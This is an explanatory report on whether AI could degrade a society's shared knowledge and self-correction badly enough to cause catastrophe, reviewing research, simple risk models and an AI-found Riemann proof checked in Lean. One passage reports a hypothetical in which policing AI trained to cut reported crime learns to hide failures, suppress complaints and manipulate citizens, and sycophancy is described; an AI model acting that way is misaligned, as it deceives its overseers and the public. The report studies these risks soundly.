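# Could AI damage shared knowledge badly enough to cause a catastrophe?

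## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could do lasting damage to how a society finds out what is true, and that this damage could lead to a catastrophe. People have always believed false things, and societies survive this because doctors, courts, journalists and statisticians catch enough of the errors in time. These researchers argue that AI could weaken or overwhelm this correction until a society facing a deadly threat can no longer agree that the threat exists or work out what to do about it.

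A pandemic is probably the easiest case to picture. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, imagine a virus more virulent than the one behind Covid-19, with various groups exploiting the crisis to spread falsehoods. The paper leaves the details open. In one version, a health agency publishes its advice, and within hours thousands of fake doctors contradict it in convincing videos. Chatbots tell worried users what they hope to hear, and people dismiss real footage of full hospitals because anyone could have generated it. Some people take dangerous remedies and others refuse a vaccine that works. More people die than the same virus would have killed in a society that could still settle questions of fact. Here the virus causes the deaths and AI only affects how many there are, so the answer to this report's question depends heavily on whether damaged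 knowledge can cause a catastrophe directly or only makes other dangers worse.

### The terms

*Epistemic* means related to knowledge. A society's *collective epistemics* are the ways it finds out what is true, spreads that knowledge, corrects errors and uses what it knows to make decisions. In a heatwave, for example, hospitals report deaths, a statistics office adds them up and newspapers print the total. An outside researcher notices that one region counted its dead twice, the office revises the figure, and a ministry decides whether to open cooling centres. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work. *Epistemic institutions* are the bodies and practices that produce or check knowledge for others, such as science, courts, the press and official statistics. *Collective epistemic degradation* is a lasting decline in how well a society's collective epistemics work. A viral hoax,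 however many people believe it, counts only if it leaves the society worse at handling later ones.

An *AI model* is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by hand. A *chatbot* is a product, such as ChatGPT, that lets people converse with a text-generating model. The claim also covers systems other than chatbots, and Clarke and Whittlestone include the algorithms that choose what social media users see, which shape beliefs without generating text. The same model can also be used in many products, so its mistakes can appear in sources that look independent.

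In this report, a *catastrophe* is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead reserves the word for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second possibility matters here because a society that permanently lost the ability to notice its own mistakes might qualify even if nobody died. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) likewise counts a permanent dystopia as existential.

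These thresholds change what a probability means. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Its 272 experts rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise. On average, those who rated false or misleading information from AI gave it a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). But the study counted a financial loss above 100 billion US dollars as catastrophic, as well as intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as a global collapse of democracy, so the figure is not a 12.8% chance of a million deaths. It also covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, since the study rated deliberate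 disinformation and "loss of consensus reality" as separate risks.

The loss of consensus reality, meaning the facts that nearly everyone in a society treats as settled, is closer to the claim at issue. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts for their top three concerns out of 24 risks, 21.6% included it, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have received if choices had been spread evenly. So the concern is fairly common among people who study AI risk. This is evidence about their opinions, though, and Saeri and colleagues describe their probabilities as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

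### Where the danger fits among others

Researchers usually sort AI dangers by what goes wrong. In *misuse*, a person sets out to do harm with a system that may work as designed. In *misalignment*, the system pursues goals that its makers did not intend. An *accident* is a failure that nobody wanted, such as a medical chatbot giving the wrong dose. *Structural risk* arises when AI changes the situation in which people, firms or states act, so that harm can follow even if nothing malfunctions and nobody intends it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) lists this category alongside accidents and misuse. Any of these can cause epistemic degradation. Hendrycks and colleagues classify it as malicious use. Grey and Segerie classify it as systemic risk, their nearest equivalent to structural risk, but add that some actors pollute the information environment on purpose. *AI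 for epistemics*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, treats unintended and malicious damage as a spectrum, because a propagandist can exploit confusion that nobody planned. The overlap matters in practice because a law against political deepfakes would not stop a newspaper from replacing its reporters with generated text to save money.

### How the claim developed

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for AI researchers, contains an early version of the claim. It lists "eroded epistemics" among eight hazards that might contribute to an existential catastrophe. The term refers to a loss of human rationality caused by a flood of misinformation or by highly persuasive and manipulative AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika reasoned that states and political parties already use technology to persuade people, and that strong AI could tailor disinformation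 to each person at scale or produce arguments that inflame crowds. They expected this to worsen collective decisions and radicalise some individuals, and thought it might erode consensus reality. The entry is only a few sentences long and cites no studies, and the paper labels all eight hazards speculative.

More useful than the entry itself, perhaps, is the way Hendrycks and Mazeika break down risk in general:

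Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to cope

The signs stand for interaction between the factors, and the formula is not meant for exact calculation. Their example is a chemical plant. The owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from towns, and vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The ability to cope covers what happens after an accident. In the imagined pandemic, bad information raises exposure when people ignore warnings and vulnerability when they refuse a vaccine, and it lowers the ability to cope when hospitals and ministries act on wrong figures. It does not change the hazard, which is the virus itself.

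Clarke and Whittlestone gave the idea a fuller treatment in the same year. They named "epistemic processes", meaning the production and spread of information and the tools people use to judge claims and make decisions, as one of five areas in which AI could change the far future. They thought AI could improve these processes or damage them. Machine learning had already helped to predict the spread of Zika and Covid-19, and better systems might catch outbreaks much earlier. But persuasion tools in the hands of many competing groups could split the public into communities that hardly talk to each other. People who know that fakes are common may also stop trusting any source, including the good ones. The link they drew to mass death rests mainly on the Covid-19 pandemic. They judged that too little trust in public health advice likely caused the reluctance to take vaccines and wear masks, which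 made the pandemic worse. That is a reasonable reading, but they did not attribute the reluctance to AI.

Elsewhere in the same survey, Clarke and Whittlestone describe a route that involves no propagandist. In their example, a government hands law enforcement to AI systems trained to minimise *reported* crime. Reported crime falls, at first because policing improves, and later because the systems have learned to hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens. By then society invests less in training people to do the work, and the systems are hiding the information that would reveal the problem. Clarke and Whittlestone present this as an example of misalignment, but it is equally an example of a society losing its means of checking what is actually happening.

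A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues shifted the emphasis to persuasion and described two opposite ways of losing consensus reality. In one, many actors use AI to spread personalised falsehoods, some of them through chatbots that users regard as friends. In the other, a few companies or governments come to control the sources that people still trust. Attempts to fix the first problem could cause the second, since a public that relies on AI fact-checkers to settle what is true becomes vulnerable to their failures, or to whoever hacks them. Hendrycks and colleagues don't describe how either would lead to large numbers of deaths. Their account of bioterrorism includes a story in which millions die, but their discussion of persuasion ends with a society that cannot cooperate, solve collective problems or sensibly discuss the risks of AI. An argument that this leads to catastrophe has to add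 a further danger that such a society fails to handle.

The broadest recent statement comes from a group of 30 authors who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, define epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep a healthy information environment. They name three mechanisms:

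- *Persuasion and manipulation*, which includes deliberate political or economic manipulation and also harm that nobody intends, for instance from sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.
- *Cognitive offloading*, in which people hand their thinking to AI and may lose the skill.
- *Feedback loops*, in which people and AI systems keep drawing on each other's output, so that the range of ideas available to both narrows.

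Yang and colleagues gather evidence for each mechanism and argue that the three probably amplify one another. Their claim is wider than the one Hendrycks and Mazeika made in 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed the loss of human know-how separately, as "enfeeblement", and didn't mention feedback loops in their entry on eroded epistemics. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of similar effects, namely epistemic distortion, collective cognitive atrophy and homogenisation. This agreement among researchers is some reason to look closely, but it doesn't establish that any of these effects is large.

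Yang and colleagues link epistemics to catastrophe only tentatively, writing that humanity's ability to handle AI risks and other risks may depend on how resilient its epistemic institutions are. They also think AI could improve collective epistemics more than any earlier tool, although they do not expect that to happen by default. They argue that the risk deserves action, but they do not forecast collapse.

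### The argument in four premises

None of these works lays out every step between a misleading chatbot and a million deaths. Put together, they suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Failures of shared knowledge can cause or permit mass death.
2. AI weakens shared knowledge by identifiable mechanisms.
3. The damage reaches the decisions on which a catastrophe turns.
4. Correction comes too late or fails.

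The premises call for quite different kinds of evidence, and strong support for one does little for the rest.

Premise 1 is about history and does not mention AI. Supporting it requires examples of disasters in which people or their rulers acted on false beliefs, and in which better knowledge would have saved a large share of the dead. The second condition is harder to meet. A famine is a poor example if the ruler knew that people were starving and didn't care, because the ruler didn't lack knowledge. A disease that nobody at the time could have understood is also a poor example. The best examples would be disasters where somebody knew the truth but the society had no working way to learn it or act on it.

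To test premise 2, researchers need to compare people or institutions that use AI with similar ones that do not, for long enough to tell a lasting decline from a passing effect. An experiment in which a chatbot shifts opinions for an afternoon shows that a mechanism exists, but does not show what happens to a whole society in which rival chatbots push in different directions and other AI tools catch errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), harms from AI-generated media now have robust empirical support, while the case for some other emerging risks still rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

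Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Most false beliefs never affect a decision that could kill a million people. A handful of officials, generals or heads of AI companies make some of these decisions, and they have their own advisers and sources. Millions of ordinary people make others, such as whether to accept a vaccine. To support the premise, researchers would have to trace the damage from a belief to a decision, using records of what decision-makers read and relied on, or experiments with the kind of people who make such choices. Hendrycks and Mazeika would object to requiring too neat a chain. They point out that modern safety analysis treats accidents in complex systems as the product of many interacting factors, and that a search for one root cause misses the diffuse ones. They are right, but if any vague contribution counts, almost no observation could count against the premise. Someone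 defending it should at least be able to say which decision would have gone differently without the damage.

Premise 4 concerns speed. *AI for epistemics* argues that a good start compounds, because people with good information are better at recognising which tools improve their reasoning, as arguably happened in the Scientific Revolution. Bad epistemic conditions can also sustain themselves. For example, cults often require members to cut off friends and relatives who would question the group. The article also describes self-correcting forces, and concludes that either good or bad conditions could result. To settle the question, one would want to know how fast AI-related errors spread, how fast institutions notice and repair them, and whether the same AI systems weaken those institutions.

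How quickly a society must correct its errors depends on the danger it faces. In a pandemic, a correction that arrives six months late may lead to a million deaths, even if the society then recovers completely. Damaged knowledge alone could cause an existential catastrophe only if correction failed permanently, and even a long record of slow corrections would be weak evidence of permanent failure.

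## Two things AI could damage: what people believe and how a society corrects itself

AI could damage the contents of shared knowledge, so that more people believe false things. It could also damage the institutions that detect and correct falsehoods. Either can happen without the other. A rumour that a common vaccine causes infertility could persuade half a country while its medicines regulator goes on testing vaccines and publishing honest results. If a government closed its statistics office, people would still remember the last unemployment figure, which would be roughly right at first, but a year later they would have to guess the current rate.

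In an imaginary *mistaken society*, most people hold many false beliefs about medicine, economics and history, some picked up from chatbots. Its scientists still repeat one another's experiments, its newspapers compete to expose one another's errors, and its courts make witnesses answer questions. In an imaginary *dependent society*, nearly everything people believe is true because everyone asks the same excellent AI. Nobody can check the answers, since the laboratories and newsrooms closed once they no longer seemed worth their cost. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "epistemia" for a related condition, in which people feel that they know something without having done the work of judging it. They connect it to the unreliability of language models, but the dependent society would have the same problem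 even though its AI is almost always right.

In ordinary times the dependent society is better off, because the mistaken society probably has more preventable deaths every year. A pandemic that calls for mass cooperation could also kill a great many people in the mistaken society before its scientists persuade the public. But the dependent society is probably closer to a catastrophe it can't recover from, because nobody there can notice if its AI is wrong about something deadly.

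### Why correction matters more when the world changes

A rough calculation shows how much depends on correction. Suppose that each year a share *u* of a society's true beliefs become false because the world has changed, and that its institutions correct a share *c* of the false ones. The share of false beliefs then settles at

u / (u + c)

whatever share the society started with. If 1% of true beliefs go out of date each year and institutions correct 20% of the false ones, about 5% of beliefs are false in the long run. If institutions correct only 1%, half are false. If correction stays at 20% but the world changes ten times faster, a third are. The calculation treats all beliefs as equally important, and one bad year could ruin a society long before the shares settle. Still, it explains why accurate beliefs protect the dependent society only for a while.

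The formula leaves out people's choices about whether to check anything. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated those choices with 1,000 people who try to match their behaviour to a changing world. The right behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving the step, and everyone else has an 85% chance. Anyone can investigate the world directly, which works about 63% of the time after a penalty for investigating, or copy without a penalty from an AI that reflects the population's average knowledge. New people replace the dead and inherit the survivors' way of learning.

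Free copying did not increase what the population knew. The share of people with the right behaviour settled at about 58%, the same as when everyone had to investigate. Copying is more beneficial than investigating while most people investigate, so copying spreads. But then fewer people bring in fresh information and the AI's answers get worse, until copying is no more beneficial than investigating. Alan Rogers found the same pattern in 1988 for people who copy each other, and it is now called Rogers' paradox.

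The population knew more when people checked the AI's answer and investigated for themselves if it was wrong. If copying works 58% of the time and investigating 63%, someone who does this fails only when both fail, about 16% of the time. This assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer, an ability the dependent society has lost. In the simulations, checking also helped less when the world changed very fast, and an AI that rarely updated did more harm.

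Collins and colleagues found that checking hardly mattered when an AI investigated the world itself, successfully and using few resources. Such an AI substantially improved the population's knowledge whether or not people checked it. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports that choosing well among many different AI systems also removed the paradox in a similar model. So reliance on AI need not make a society worse informed, but relying on one unchecked system is safe only while its own investigations go well.

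### Seven failure modes

Real institutions can fail in more ways than the simulations allow. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, describes seven such failures. It treats government as a loop in which citizens send demands and information to institutions, which process them and return decisions in a form citizens can contest.

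| Target | Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer ways of framing a problem |
| Beliefs | Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants agree with users in private, and the users' views harden |
| Institutional processing | Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more AI-written submissions than they can read |
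| Institutional processing | Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check and correct it |
| Accountability | Unauditable authority | Governments and firms make decisions with AI that nobody can reconstruct |
| Accountability | Normative centralisation | Governments that buy AI models also import the developers' rules about what is acceptable |
| Accountability and the rest of the loop | Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens' work and cooperation, so they have less reason to answer to them |

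Only two of the seven start with what people believe. The other five could begin even if citizens were well informed, and better-behaved AI models would not prevent all of them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that a perfectly honest model still makes it easy to overwhelm a public office. They also argue that training methods cause some of the damage even when they work as intended, since training a model to be agreeable and uncontroversial can narrow the range of ideas it expresses.

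Unauditable authority comes closest to the dependent society. A court can cross-examine an official who refuses someone a benefit. An AI model can also generate reasons for a refusal, but they may not describe how it reached the decision. Even if they did, nobody could review millions of decisions individually. Trade secrecy may also keep investigators from examining the model at all.

### The gap between producing and checking claims

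Public offices have always depended on complaining taking effort. After the 2020 US election, activists sent local election offices so many records requests that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff away from running elections. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use this case to show that an office can be overwhelmed without advanced technology. AI removes most of the remaining effort. It also makes honest letters harder to interpret, because officials can no longer treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares a lot.

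A small increase in workload can create a large backlog. An office that can handle 100 cases a day and receives 90 keeps up. If daily cases rise by a fifth, to 108, the backlog grows by 8 a day. After 250 working days it reaches 2,000 cases, and a new applicant waits about a month. If each case also takes longer to read, the office falls behind faster.

Something like this may be happening in Britain. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of a *Guardian* report, describes AI-generated complaints to public bodies that take minutes to produce and hours to check. An association of local government lawyers said that most complaints had become ten times longer, and that the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. Some complaints cite foreign court cases that do not apply in Britain, but staff still have to work out whether the complaint contains a real grievance. The rise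 in numbers is sometimes modest. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, 5% above the previous peak.

Employment tribunals, which settle disputes between workers and employers, are under more strain. The backlog of individual claims grew by 55% in the year to March, to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. By the end of June it was about 70,000. But nobody has shown how much of the delay AI causes, and EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports that judges described its contribution as anecdotal. Guy and Tomlinson (2026) add in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* that a higher caseload can be good if it means more people have access to justice.

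Obvious defences such as word limits, fees and complicated forms keep out people with little time or money along with the spam, and an AI filter that misjudges letters can deny people a hearing. A more promising option is to change how the public takes part. In 2024, when fake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading in Taiwan, the government convened 447 randomly selected citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that such advertisements fell by 94% within a year of the resulting law. One success doesn't show that the approach would work generally, but in this case AI helped an institution respond faster.

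The same gap exists outside government offices. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 voters in New Hampshire, and investigators in several states had to trace the source. Anyone correcting a false claim has to find its variants, find out where they came from, write a rebuttal and get it to the same audience in time. Fake evidence makes this harder, but true and harmless material can also take up checkers' time.

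### The Riemann proof as a hard case

AI has also made checking easier in some fields. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. Maier noted in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that there was no paper to read. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for forty hours a week would need more than twenty years to read it all. Mathematicians seemed to have joined the dependent society, since they had an answer from an AI but no human could follow the reasons for it.

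But they did not have to take the answer on trust. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified the proof on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written proof checkers had accepted the logic.

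Humans still have to check the statement, because a computer will verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check than most. An AI-generated proof of another famous result, the classification of finite simple groups, rests on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups.

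Proof checkers can also have bugs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have become very good at finding them, including some in Lean's own checker. Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* how he built one that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote much of that checker under his supervision, so the same family of AI models helped to produce both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. That would be worrying if it were the only checker, but Lean's official checker verified Breitner's, and other people's checkers independently accepted the Riemann proof.

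On 25 November a team at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted it. People are still some way from understanding the proof. Rubinstein's draft explanation of 22 November, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still leaves thirteen of the statements it relies on unproved.

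On balance, this seems to have made mathematics a stronger institution. Mathematicians became better at catching errors, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check without trusting Claude or Anthropic. But mathematicians have lost something if they never understand why the theorem is true, especially if they eventually lose so much skill that nobody can judge whether a statement means what it should. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale machine checking but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

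Little of this carries over to medicine or politics. A Lean proof contains everything a program needs to check it, but to check a claim about a virus, somebody has to collect samples and run trials.

### How to measure each kind of damage

Surveys can measure damage to what people believe. Researchers could ask the same factual questions every year, along with some whose answers had recently changed, and record whether people were right and how confident they were. But a society that depended on AI would get nearly full marks until its AI failed, so surveys alone are not enough to detect damage to how it corrects itself.

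For institutions, a better measure is the time from when an error is published to when a correction reaches most of the people who rely on it. Retractions are harder to interpret. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and about a month later three had been retracted over a sign error. That could mean the papers contain few errors or that few people have read them closely. To tell the difference, somebody would have to re-examine a random sample, or plant known errors and count how many the institution catches.

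The independence of sources also matters. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 0.25%. If both rely on the same AI model, they may miss the full 5%. Counting sources is therefore not enough, and we also need to check whether they tend to be wrong about the same questions. *Value of independence between experts* argues that autonomy alone does not make experts more reliable, and that groups accept fewer errors when they examine a claim from a wider range of critical viewpoints.

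Better measurements are still mostly proposals. In *Epistemic Destabilization*, Singh (2025) suggests four warning signs of collapse, including fatigue among overloaded checkers, but analyses no new data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want researchers to simulate public consultations with AI agents and find the volume of comments at which officials can no longer pick out the useful ones.

### Whether institutions can be better than their members

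One might object that the distinction is artificial, because people with false beliefs will run institutions badly. If judges, editors and officials absorb the same errors from AI, courts and newspapers will pass those errors on. Voters who distrust science may also stop paying for it.

A partial reply is that a well-organised group can be more reliable than its members. In *The Independence Thesis* (2011), Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks studied a mathematical model in which researchers repeatedly choose between options with uncertain results, such as medical treatments, and see the results of their closest colleagues. Their theorems suggest that a method that would be irrational for a lone researcher can be acceptable, or even necessary, in a community. For example, a doctor who never gives up on a favourite treatment learns little when working alone, but among colleagues with other favourites,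 that stubbornness can keep the whole group from abandoning a good treatment too early.

It is less clear how often rational groups with irrational members exist outside models, and Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about supposed real-world cases. The reply works best when people make different mistakes, because one person can then catch what another misses. It fails if everyone takes the same error from the same source, or if the false belief is about how or when to check claims. A court can function with judges who hold false beliefs about nutrition, but not for long if they think AI-generated evidence needs no cross-examination. It would therefore be useful to survey judges, editors and officials separately from the public, and ask them when they think an AI's answer needs checking.

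## Direct cause of catastrophe or a factor that worsens other dangers

Whether AI damages people's beliefs or how they correct them, the damage still has to lead to a catastrophe somehow. In the imagined pandemic, it did so by making a virus deadlier. Researchers who study existential risk call this kind of cause an *existential risk factor*, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) summarises his definition as a situation or event that may not threaten humanity's future directly, but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive the war itself, but the war could push the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop even more dangerous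 ones.

Whether something is a direct cause or a risk factor depends on the outcome. A great-power war could easily kill a million people, which would make it a direct cause of catastrophe but only a risk factor for human extinction. Damaged shared knowledge could also be a direct cause of one outcome and a risk factor for another.

### A simple model

The total risk of catastrophe over some period is roughly

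d + h × f

where *d* is the chance that damaged knowledge causes a catastrophe without any other danger, *h* is the chance that another danger such as a pandemic arises, and *f* is the chance that the response to it fails badly enough for a catastrophe to follow.

Suppose, for illustration, that *d* is zero, *h* is 5% and *f* is 10%. The total risk is then 0.5%. If people stop believing health advice and *f* rises to 30%, the risk triples to 1.5%, even though a pandemic is no more likely. Damaged knowledge could also raise *h*, for instance if inspectors relied on a faulty AI model and missed safety lapses at laboratories that store dangerous viruses. If *h* rises to 8% as well, the total risk is 2.4%, almost five times the original 0.5%.

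Each danger a society faces has its own *h* and *f*. Damaged knowledge might greatly increase *f* for a pandemic, in which millions of people have to cooperate for months, but hardly change it for a nuclear exchange that is over in an hour. To find *d*, one can imagine a world without pandemics, wars or any other separate danger, and ask how much risk remains.

### How AI could worsen other dangers

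Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen wanted to know whether AI could contribute to existential risk without any great leap in its capabilities. They were writing in 2022 and had in mind mainly the algorithms that choose search results and social media posts. Companies that depend on advertising design these algorithms to hold people's attention, which favours angry and divisive material. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the resulting polarisation makes politicians less willing to compromise, so that legislatures struggle to pass laws against serious dangers of any kind. They also describe more specific paths:

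| Danger | Path through damaged knowledge | Other paths from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | People who distrust officials ignore quarantines and refuse masks or vaccines | AI helps someone design a pathogen, or rivalry pushes states towards biological weapons |
| Climate change | The public and politicians cannot agree on the danger or on what to do | Training AI models uses energy, and AI helps companies find oil and gas |
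| Nuclear war | The public becomes less able to act together to limit the danger | An AI arms race or new cyber capabilities make a first strike more likely |
| Unaligned AI | Politics becomes worse at handling dangers in general | Developers in a race neglect safety |

Pandemics and climate change are the only dangers for which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain in detail how damaged shared knowledge could make them worse. They mention in passing that collective action can affect the danger of nuclear war, but their detailed account of that danger is about rivalry between states. The same is true of unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of humans). They tentatively judge that AI's effect on relations between states deserves particular attention, because it bears on five of the six sources of existential risk they consider.

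They give no probabilities and deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. If AI catches outbreaks earlier, as Clarke and Whittlestone hoped, it could lower *f* for pandemics by more than misinformation raises it. The paper therefore gives good reasons to think AI can worsen other dangers by affecting what people believe, but no reason to think it does so on balance.

### The claim that information threats are existential in their own right

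Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen add that some scholars regard threats to the information ecosystem as existential even without their effect on other dangers. Their only source for this is an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity researcher at Stanford University. Lin (2019) argued that corrupted information does more than multiply the risks from nuclear weapons and climate change. He worried about *cyber-enabled information warfare*, the use of technologies such as social media and AI to influence people in ways that serve an adversary. If it spread, he thought it could lead to a global "information dystopia" in which logic, truth and reality no longer support democratic government, and hostility to Enlightenment values undermines civilisation.

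Lin (2021) explained how this might happen in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. American free-speech law assumes that people can answer falsehoods with more speech if there is time for full discussion. But people now meet far more claims than they can compare, and they have less time to compare them. They judge most things by quick intuition and tend to reject facts that threaten a group they belong to. Technology companies make money by serving these habits. Lin cited a study of Twitter in which false news spread faster and more widely than true news.

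This account plausibly explains how falsehoods could win arguments for years, but not why they would keep winning forever or what would kill large numbers of people. Lin's claim in 2021 also seems to have been narrower than his earlier one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Congressional testimony* (2021), he called information warfare an existential threat to US society and democracy. A country could lose its democracy without endangering humanity's future, so Lin would also need to show that the dystopia would spread across the world and that people could never escape it.

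### Whether damaged knowledge could cause a catastrophe alone

A dystopia with no way out would be a case of *epistemic lock-in*, a state in which a society can no longer correct its beliefs. For example, everyone might learn from AI models that a certain group of people cannot really suffer, and society might treat this group cruelly for the rest of history. This could be an existential catastrophe even without a pandemic, a war or a fall in population. Lock-in is probably the most important direct route to catastrophe, because it is the only one that could plausibly be existential without a second danger.

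It is hard for a society to stay mistaken forever. If it has a 1% chance each year of noticing its mistake, the chance that it is still mistaken is about 37% after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. For the mistake to be permanent, the yearly chance of noticing it has to be extremely close to zero. False beliefs about farming or medicine would probably not last that long, because crops would fail or patients would die, and somebody would eventually look for the reason. False beliefs about history, or about whose suffering matters, might last much longer because acting on them causes no obvious failure.

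A government could also keep a false belief in place by punishing anyone who questions it, but then the repression is at least as much to blame as the belief. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, trace the risk of a permanent repressive regime to AI surveillance rather than misinformation. A society that had stopped checking its AI would be a clearer case of damaged knowledge directly causing a catastrophe, though there would also have to be a reason why nobody ever started checking again.

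Incitement to mass violence could be a direct cause in a different way. Suppose AI-generated messages convince the people of one region that their neighbours are about to attack, so they attack first. The false belief supplies the motive, and no virus or natural disaster is needed. But killing a million people also takes weapons and organisation, and usually a state that takes part or fails to intervene. One way to classify such a case is to ask whether the killing would have happened on a similar scale without the falsehoods. If an army was already preparing to invade, the propaganda mostly made an existing danger worse. If the two regions had been living in peace, it makes more sense to count the deaths under *d*. Many real cases would fall in between, because propagandists usually exploit existing grievances. It is hard to see how incitement would lead to extinction unless the violence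 grew into a war with nuclear or biological weapons, which are a second danger.

The third possible route is a collapse of coordination. People who can't agree on basic facts may be unable to keep a complex society running. However, people who disagree about who won an election can still run a waterworks together if they agree on how the pumps work. The loss of shared knowledge would kill people directly only if it extended to practical knowledge like this. For example, shops might be unable to tell real orders from fake ones, or hospitals might no longer know which drug records to trust.

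False beliefs can sometimes cause serious damage on their own, as in a bank run. If enough customers wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A run on many banks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would be much less likely to kill a million people unless it stopped deliveries of food or medicine for weeks. Damage to shared knowledge seems more likely to lead to catastrophe indirectly, by leaving a society unable to coordinate a response when something else goes wrong.

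### Gradual collapse and interacting harms

So far, the second danger has been something large, like a pandemic, but a smaller one might be enough to cause a catastrophe if society is already weak. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, it happens abruptly, for instance when a superintelligent AI destroys humanity in pursuit of some goal. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up until a triggering event causes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover. Manipulation and misinformation might wear down trust while cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses weaken governments and markets. Because these systems depend on one another, even a modest shock could then make one fail and bring down the rest.

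Damaged knowledge can be the underlying cause of a collapse, and not only a risk factor, even when a second danger triggers it. This is so if society has become fragile enough for a modest shock to trigger the collapse, since such a shock is likely to happen soon. Suppose that a healthy society collapses only after a shock so severe that it has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year. Over ten years, the chance of collapse is about 1%. If the society becomes so fragile that a shock with a 10% yearly chance is enough, the ten-year chance rises to about 65%, and it would be odd to blame the shock. Doctors reason similarly when a person with AIDS dies of an infection that a healthy person would have fought off. They still regard HIV as the underlying cause.

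The accumulative hypothesis depends on societies failing to repair the damage from one disruption before the next. Most societies go through scandals, cyberattacks and recessions without coming closer to collapse. Kasirzadeh understandably does not try to work out where the critical threshold lies, but this makes the hypothesis difficult to test, since a society on the edge of collapse might look much like one with ordinary problems.

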